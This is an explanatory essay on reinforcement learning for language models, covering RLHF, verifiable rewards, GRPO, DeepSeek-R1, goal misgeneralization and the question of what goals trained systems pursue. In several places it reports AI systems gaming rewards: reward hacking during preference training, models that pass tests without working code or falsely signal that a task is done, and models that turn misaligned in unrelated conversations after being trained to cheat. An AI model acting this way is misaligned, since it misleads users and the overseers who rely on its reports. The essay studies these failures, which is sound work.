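No program can reliably check a condolence letter or an explanation of inflation. People struggle to score such texts consistently, but they find it easier to say which of two is better. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that such comparisons are enough to train an agent. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the robot could do backflips without anyone having written a formula for one.

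In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same idea to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

The developer first collects comparisons by showing people two or more answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

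P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chose A is 73%. Training again uses cross-entropy loss, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In either case, the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual choice more probable.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. People no longer need to read each answer, so the model can learn from far more answers than people could grade.

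The comparisons are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that any two of InstructGPT's raters agreed only 72% of the time. The raters don't have to be human. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar for its model R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the team kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

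### How far a reward can move the model

If training only maximized reward, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward, because giving any probability to the second-best answer lowers the average reward. Researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation, dialogue and story writing, where models trained on reward alone produced less fluent and more repetitive text.

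Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model, π_ref. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The first is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

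The best policy has an exact formula, and its derivation is short. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution, J(π) becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change Z, and the divergence is never below zero, so J is highest when π equals π*.

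For example, suppose the reference model gives a blunt answer with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for blunt and 1 for polite. With β at 0.5, the polite answer's probability is multiplied by e², or 7.39, which gives 0.739, while the blunt answer's stays at 0.9. Dividing each by their sum, 1.639, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 for blunt and 0.45 for polite. The model still gives the blunt answer more often, although that answer earns no reward. Always giving the polite answer would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15, which is worse than the 0.1 the model would score if left unchanged.

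The result depends heavily on β. With β = 5, the probability of the polite answer rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, while with β = 0.1 it rises above 0.999.

### Is RLHF "barely" reinforcement learning?

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that RLHF is "just barely RL". Karpathy compared it with an imaginary AlphaGo trained without the results of its games. People would choose the board position they liked better from each pair, a reward model would be trained to predict their choices, and the program would be trained to get high ratings from that model. It would be unlikely to become superhuman, and with enough training it would find absurd positions that the reward model happened to rate highly.

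Korbak and colleagues object to the label for a different reason. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. On this view, RLHF is a way to infer what the original model would write, given that the answer should be good.

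They mainly argue that the penalty matters more than the method. Reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while methods other than reinforcement learning that pull a model towards a target distribution work about as well. A program can even reach π* without changing any weights. In the example above, it could draw answers from the reference model, keep every polite one, and keep each blunt one with probability e⁻², or about 0.135. The answers it keeps would be 55% blunt and 45% polite.

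The formula supports the "barely" claim when β is large. With β at 0.5, a one-point reward makes an answer at most 7.4 times as probable, so an answer that the original model gives once in a billion attempts stays extremely rare. But DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for one of its models. At that value, a one-point reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, and practically all of the probability under π* goes to rewarded answers. The derivation doesn't depend on human feedback, so the same formula would hold for a program rewarded for winning at Go.

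Training also rarely reaches π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain the fairly regular curve that reward follows as this distance grows during training.

By the usual definition, RLHF is reinforcement learning, since the model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Karpathy's complaint about the reward is the stronger objection, but it doesn't apply where a program can check the answer. Episodes in ordinary RLHF are also very short. Each is a single answer, and the model observes nothing new from its environment while writing it.

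### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites such checks as one reason this kind of training became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

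Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tested RLVR alone by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without showing it any example conversations. They called the result R1-Zero. For each problem, they used a short prompt to have the model write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. The team did not reward the reasoning, and it avoided learned reward models for these problems because models tend to find ways to exploit them during large-scale training.

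The training method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. The program then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes every token in that answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. The group's mean acts as the baseline in the policy gradient, so the developer doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected return.

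Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

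In each round, the model generates 8,192 answers, which the program divides among 16 updates. By the later updates, the model has changed a little since it generated those answers. GRPO therefore limits how much any update can gain by changing an answer's probability. It also includes a KL penalty.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score was 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each problem. Its answers also became much longer, because the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Nobody had rewarded length or checking directly, but longer answers that included checking were more often correct.

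R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between imitation and reward. The table shows how three scores changed. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how often the tested model's answers beat those of another model.

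| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checked rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Checked rewards, plus one for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of selected reasoning and general writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
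| R1 | Checked rewards and preference rewards together | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Rewards for checked answers mainly improved the model's mathematics. The final stage added preference rewards and mainly improved its AlpacaEval score. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in an unintended way.

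### From one answer to many steps

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It also improved little on software engineering, because the tests took so long to run that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Developers have since extended the method to tasks where the model must act many times before it receives a reward.

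Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The developer prepares a simulated computer that contains the faulty program, along with tests that are hidden from the model. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the files. The simulated computer runs the command and returns the output, which is added to the model's context, and the model writes its next command. After about 50 commands, the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed. The tests then run, and the model receives a reward of 1 if they pass or 0 if they fail.

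A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs to solve it, but here the model has to find information. Each action changes what it can observe next, so the task is sequential in the same sense as a game of StarCraft. If the model deletes the wrong file, it has to deal with the consequences for the rest of the episode.

The training update can stay the same. The developer starts 16 identical copies of the simulated computer, lets the model attempt the task in each, and compares the results. Training normally skips the text the computer returns, since the model didn't write it. The formula for the best policy also still applies. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of steps instead of single answers, although no policy can change the odds of events outside its control.

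It is harder, however, to tell which actions led to success. A successful attempt may include ten useless commands, and training makes those more probable along with the useful ones. Training needs many attempts to separate the two. Each attempt may take minutes, and the computer has to be reset each time, which is one reason developers use simulated computers instead of live ones.

In return, the model trains on situations created by its own mistakes, which Ross's first network never did. In a 2025 study described by Understanding AI, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained models on the same tasks by either imitation or reward. Imitation usually worked faster on familiar problems, but models trained that way got worse at unfamiliar ones as training went on. The models trained by reward did almost as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones.

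Training on tool use also seems to carry over to new tasks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 industry analysis by SemiAnalysis, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could zoom in on a photograph, run calculations and work out where it was taken, though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do this.

### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

Pretraining used to take nearly all of the computing power. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the computing power used for pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Training with rewards came later and used little computing power at first. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours to make R1 from its base model, about 5% of the roughly 2.7 million it used to pretrain that model. In December 2025 the company reported that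 all the training after pretraining for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computing power as pretraining.

SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that labs' spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pretraining. Its later article *RL Environments and RL for Science* reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came entirely from training done after pretraining.

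The highest published share comes from Cursor, the code-editor company. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that the same is now true at the frontier laboratories, but one company's disclosure can't establish that, and the largest laboratories don't usually publish how they divide computing power between the two stages.

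A training stage's share of computing power is also a poor measure of how much the model learns from it. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a whole answer, even one that is 8,000 tokens long.

### Does reward add abilities?

R1-Zero's higher score could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time will usually fail in a single attempt, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

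They compared models from several families with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained versions scored higher when k was small. As k grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training so far | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
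| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as reliable, but there were fewer problems it could solve at all. In another test, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

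Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read every solution that reached the right answer on the 25 hardest grade-school problems the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

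Some results from 2026 support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all 29. In short training runs, much of the apparent gain came from learning to format the answer properly. Longer training also modestly improved the mathematics. The share of correct answers rose from 30% to 41% when graders ignored the format.

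Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked where in an answer the gain comes from. They let a base model write, but substituted the RLVR-trained version's next token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of it.

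The training is less superficial than these figures may make it look. The trained model had to run at every step to supply the right tokens, and each one changed everything that followed, making the answers almost twice as long. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own first choice at the same points, the score rose by only 1.5 percentage points over "Alright" alone, compared with 5.2 with the trained model's tokens. They also could not reproduce the gain on AIME by making the base model favour its most probable answers more strongly, so the training did more than strengthen that preference.

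The opposing case starts from a weakness in GRPO. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its answers are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems that would require new reasoning. A standard training run may therefore fail to add abilities because the model never gets a correct answer to learn from.

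Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with puzzles in a programming language they had invented. Their starting model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO did not improve it. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, until the model very occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps it still solved fewer than 1%. Then its success rate suddenly rose, and it ended up solving all 100 test puzzles.

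In separate experiments, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar tasks and, to a lesser extent, new combinations of skills. The models mostly failed when a task required a different kind of solution. The paper also cites ProRL, an earlier project in which much longer training let a model solve certain visual puzzles that its base model did poorly on.

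The most detailed evidence comes from a small artificial setting in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a model on single steps that rewrite strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The hard problems needed more single steps than that limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

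Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step. The model first became better at single steps and then began to combine them, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". It reused these shortcuts on later problems. Its pretraining data contained no shortcuts, but it did contain sequences of single steps. Models that saw few such sequences never learned to combine steps reliably.

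Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but soon stopped improving, because a successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in 2 of 4 successful attempts and 9 of 12 failed ones. A model trained by imitation learns the step from the two successes, while GRPO makes the step less probable because it appears in 50% of the successes but 75% of the failures.

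The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. It learned shortcuts that it had almost never produced before training, and in seven of nine cases it correctly applied one that the training had never required.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so no answer is strictly outside its range. But if it solves a problem once in a million attempts, GRPO would need an average of 62,500 groups of 16 attempts to produce one success. In practice the model can't solve that problem, so a training method that makes it solve the problem reliably has added an ability. Yue and colleagues' results show that standard RLVR often fails to do this. The later experiments show that training can do it with partial credit, or with enough practice on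 easier problems first.

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and many used four billion or fewer, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger training runs at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* states that scaling up reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they could not do before with any number of extra attempts or any amount of extra reasoning. The article also describes the available data on this scaling as thin.

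## Goals: what each kind of system can be said to pursue

People use the word "goal" for four different things in AI. For a language model trained to fix bugs, the training objective is the formula that the training program is designed to maximise, such as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward is the number each attempt earns, here 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. The instruction is text in the model's context, such as "fix the login page". The outcome is whatever the trained model steers towards, which might be a working login page, passing tests, or just a message that convinces the user the work is done.

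Developers and users write down the objective, the reward and the instruction, but not the outcome the system pursues. An observer has to infer that outcome from the system's behaviour, especially when a program can pass the tests without working.

| System | Training objective | Reward | Instruction | Outcome it steers towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Predict each game's result and the moves its search prefers | 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game | None | Winning, at least from positions like those in its training |
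| Pretrained language model | Give the actual next token a high probability | None | Whatever the text suggests | None that is easy to identify; it continues the text |
| Model trained to fix bugs | High average reward without moving far from the reference model | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 | The user's request | Usually a working program, sometimes only passing tests |

### Can a reward express every goal?

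Reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can turn a goal into a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this in its most general form as the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this hypothesis to hold.

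They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Since actions can have uncertain results, the ranking also covers lotteries, such as a coin toss between two histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if, and only if, the ranking meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
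- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. The step can shrink the difference but never reverse it.

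The last condition is new, and the others come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return again, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while averaging at most one complaint a day. Plan A earns 100 a day and draws one complaint, while plan B earns 200 and draws two. Plan A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the company tosses a coin each morning and keeps the taxi in the garage on tails. Plan A then averages 50 and half a complaint, and plan B averages 100 and one complaint. Plan B is now better because it earns more and stays within the limit. This reversal violates independence. A fine for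 each complaint would only approximate the company's goal.

Or suppose an agent must press a different button in each of two rooms. If it presses left in the first room, right is better in the second, and vice versa. The first press therefore changes which second press is better, which temporal γ-indifference rules out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks have no reward of this kind and gave an efficient way to check whether a given task has one. A simple fix for the two-room problem is to let the reward also depend on the earlier press.

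Completeness, the requirement that any two outcomes be comparable, is harder to repair. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that some philosophers consider certain values, such as happiness and justice, impossible to compare, yet a reward function has to compare them. They don't reject reward functions, but they want designers to know what they give up by using one.

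The same limits apply to the reward models used to train chat assistants. If most raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, because scores put the answers in a single order. The developer then trains the assistant on a ranking that conflicts with at least one of these majority preferences.

However, the reward hypothesis is about what a designer can express. A system trained with a perfect reward could still pursue something else.

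### Sutton's argument that language models have no goals

Sutton also uses goals to separate reinforcement learning agents from language models. He made the argument in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. A goal has to concern the world outside the system.
2. Predicting tokens does not change that world, so it is not a goal.
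3. Without a goal, there is no right thing to say or do.
4. A language model therefore has no ground truth, meaning nothing to check its answers against, and so nothing to learn from while it is in use.

Patel first proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Patel conceded that it isn't a goal about the external world. Sutton's requirement that a goal involve changing the world is reasonable, since nobody would say that a thermometer has the goal of matching the temperature. But "the world" can't mean only the physical world, because Sutton counts winning at chess as a goal. If a chessboard is part of the world, so are the files on a computer and the person talking to a chatbot.

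Predicting tokens has no effect on the outside world during pretraining. When the model is in use, however, its tokens are its actions, as Sutton himself says, and they affect what the user writes next or what a computer does. When a developer trains a model to fix bugs, those effects also determine its reward. Sutton's second step therefore describes only the pretraining stage.

Sutton's claim that nothing is right without a goal conflicts with another part of his view. He says an agent can learn a model of the world by predicting what will happen and then seeing what does. That gives it a ground truth without any reward. Pretraining has the same form, because each passage has a definite next token.

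Sutton answers that the next token shows what a person wrote, not how the world responded to something the system did. This difference is real, but it concerns where the data comes from rather than whether the learner has a goal. It is also less sharp than it sounds, because the next token in a weather record or a laboratory notebook often depends on what happened, although the model did nothing to cause it.

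In his best reply, Patel pointed out that language models had recently performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He argued that such a model does have the goal of getting the problems right, and asked why developers couldn't extend this to other areas. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof and that its developers in some way give it that goal. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a mathematician can calculate the consequences of an assumption, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world from experience.

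With this answer, Sutton gives up the general claim that language models have no goals and keeps only a claim about which goals they can learn to pursue. Bug fixing falls between his two cases, because a model often can't calculate what a command will return and has to run it to find out. The simulated computer is still a small, artificial world, and somebody has to supply the tests.

Sutton also objected that a language model doesn't change when something unexpected happens. This is true of its weights in normal use, but AlphaZero's weights don't change during a match either, and Sutton would be unlikely to say that AlphaZero has no goal.

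The argument holds for a model that has only been pretrained, but not for one that has also learned from rewards for what it did, as every major chat assistant has.

### Does an agent want its reward?

In Sutton's account, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. That defines success at the task, but a trained agent may not pursue reward, and Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it usually won't. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

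Turner's argument starts from the fact that, in a policy gradient method, the reward only scales the changes to the weights. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened only rubbish collecting, so it has no particular reason to. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

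Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible.

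Researchers who study natural agents face a related puzzle. Slides by de Font Reaulx describe two conflicting demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, but also something that people value at a basic level and try to achieve.

Turner's argument has limits. He later added a note restricting it to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The argument fits MuZero poorly, because MuZero searches for moves it predicts will bring high rewards. An algorithm that tries every action often enough will also find the reward button and learn to press it, although Turner doubts any practical agent would explore so thoroughly.

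Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will reward, and scores higher as a result, training will strengthen that reasoning by the mechanism Turner describes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

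Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its reward expresses. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

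The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. Training had correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the training levels gave it no way to tell "get the coin" from "go right".

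When the team put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward there.

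Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as "go right", but other descriptions might fit. For example, the agent could have been looking for the wall at the end of the level. To check this, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

The same test also revealed a conflict within the system. The agent's policy made it run right, but its value network gave the highest value to standing at the wall. The designers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, yet a visible coin made no clear difference to the value network's estimates.

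Similar failures appeared in other games. In one maze, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

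A chat assistant could go wrong in the same way. If the answers that raters prefer in training are both correct and confident, the rewards are the same whether the assistant has learned to aim for correctness or confidence. The difference would show only on questions where the confident answer is wrong.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Calling "go right" a goal is useful only if researchers can tell goal-directed behaviour from habit or malfunction. Langosco and colleagues tried one method in a small grid, calculating whether a path was more probable for an agent heading to some square or for an arbitrary rule about which way to move. A policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point.

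MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a score. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their score compares the best prediction based on a proposed goal with a random guess:

score = average log π_goal(action) − log(1 / number of actions)

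Here π_goal is a policy that pursues the proposed goal with some degree of reliability. The calculation uses the degree that best predicts the system's actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

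Sutton's first premise can be proved in this framework. The score is always zero for anything the system can't influence, so a model in pretraining has no goal with respect to the text it is trained on. The result doesn't cover the same model in use, where its words affect people and other programs.

The score depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation scores as perfectly goal-directed if the goal is defined by its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model by the text it writes. A researcher should instead measure something the text might bring about, such as a completed sale or a repaired program. The measure can also miss a goal that nobody thought to test, and a score from familiar situations may not hold in new ones, as the CoinRun agent showed.

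Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question: how much of its ability does a model use when someone gives it a goal? A weak model can fail at a task while doing its best, so success alone can't answer this. They compared a model's actual result with what it should have been able to achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

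In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers tested separately how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it always estimated that well. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability gives 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

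The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, even with five or fewer blocks. They often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest, although they estimated heights reasonably well when that was the only task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

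These models are now old, and reasoning models could not be tested properly because they frequently made up the environment's responses. The test also measures only how fully a model pursues a goal given in an instruction, so it can't detect goals the model might have acquired in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The agent coped well with changes that didn't make a task harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. The probes tested whether the network's activity contained information about the goal before and after the model reasoned.

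Another possible standard, besides prediction, comes from *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, in which the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. In Butlin's view, those that also use a model of the environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. By this standard, the case for having goals is stronger for AlphaZero than for DQN, which reacts to each screen without looking ahead. A language model that learned from reward could also qualify for the minimal form. It is harder to decide whether its written reasoning counts as searching ahead, because the reasoning doesn't always show what led to the action.

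### The model and the characters it plays

A pretrained language model can write a salesman's pitch and then the customer's refusal. The salesman wants to sell and the customer wants to leave, but it would be odd to say that the model wants both. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus, argues that such a model is best understood as a simulator, which produces characters who have goals without sharing any of those goals itself.

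Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar view in *Nature* in 2023 and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game keeps one object in mind throughout, whereas a chatbot gives consistent answers but may not have chosen an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. The model similarly seems to keep many possible characters open and narrow them down as it writes.

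If a language model plays characters that its context calls up, it is often better to ask which character it is playing and what that character wants than to ask what the model itself wants. This would explain how one short instruction can completely change a chatbot's apparent goals, whereas changing the goals of a system like AlphaZero would take much more training.

The role-play account fits pretrained models best. Training a model as an assistant makes one character far more probable than the rest, and rewards for completed tasks reinforce whatever behaviour completes them, whichever character the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account could do harm even if it were only playing the part of someone who fears for their life.

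The idea of roles may also explain some odd results from further training. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry and simple programs. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by fantasising about setting up a dictatorship. According to the essay *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, which discusses these experiments, a model trained to cheat infers that it is playing the kind of character who cheats, and then acts like that character elsewhere.

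The main evidence is that the bad behaviour may not spread if the training prompt describes the data as bad. The model trains on the same cheating, but the cheating no longer has to imply anything about the model's own character. This fits the idea of roles well, although it doesn't show that the network infers its character from the data.

### Models that aim at the grader

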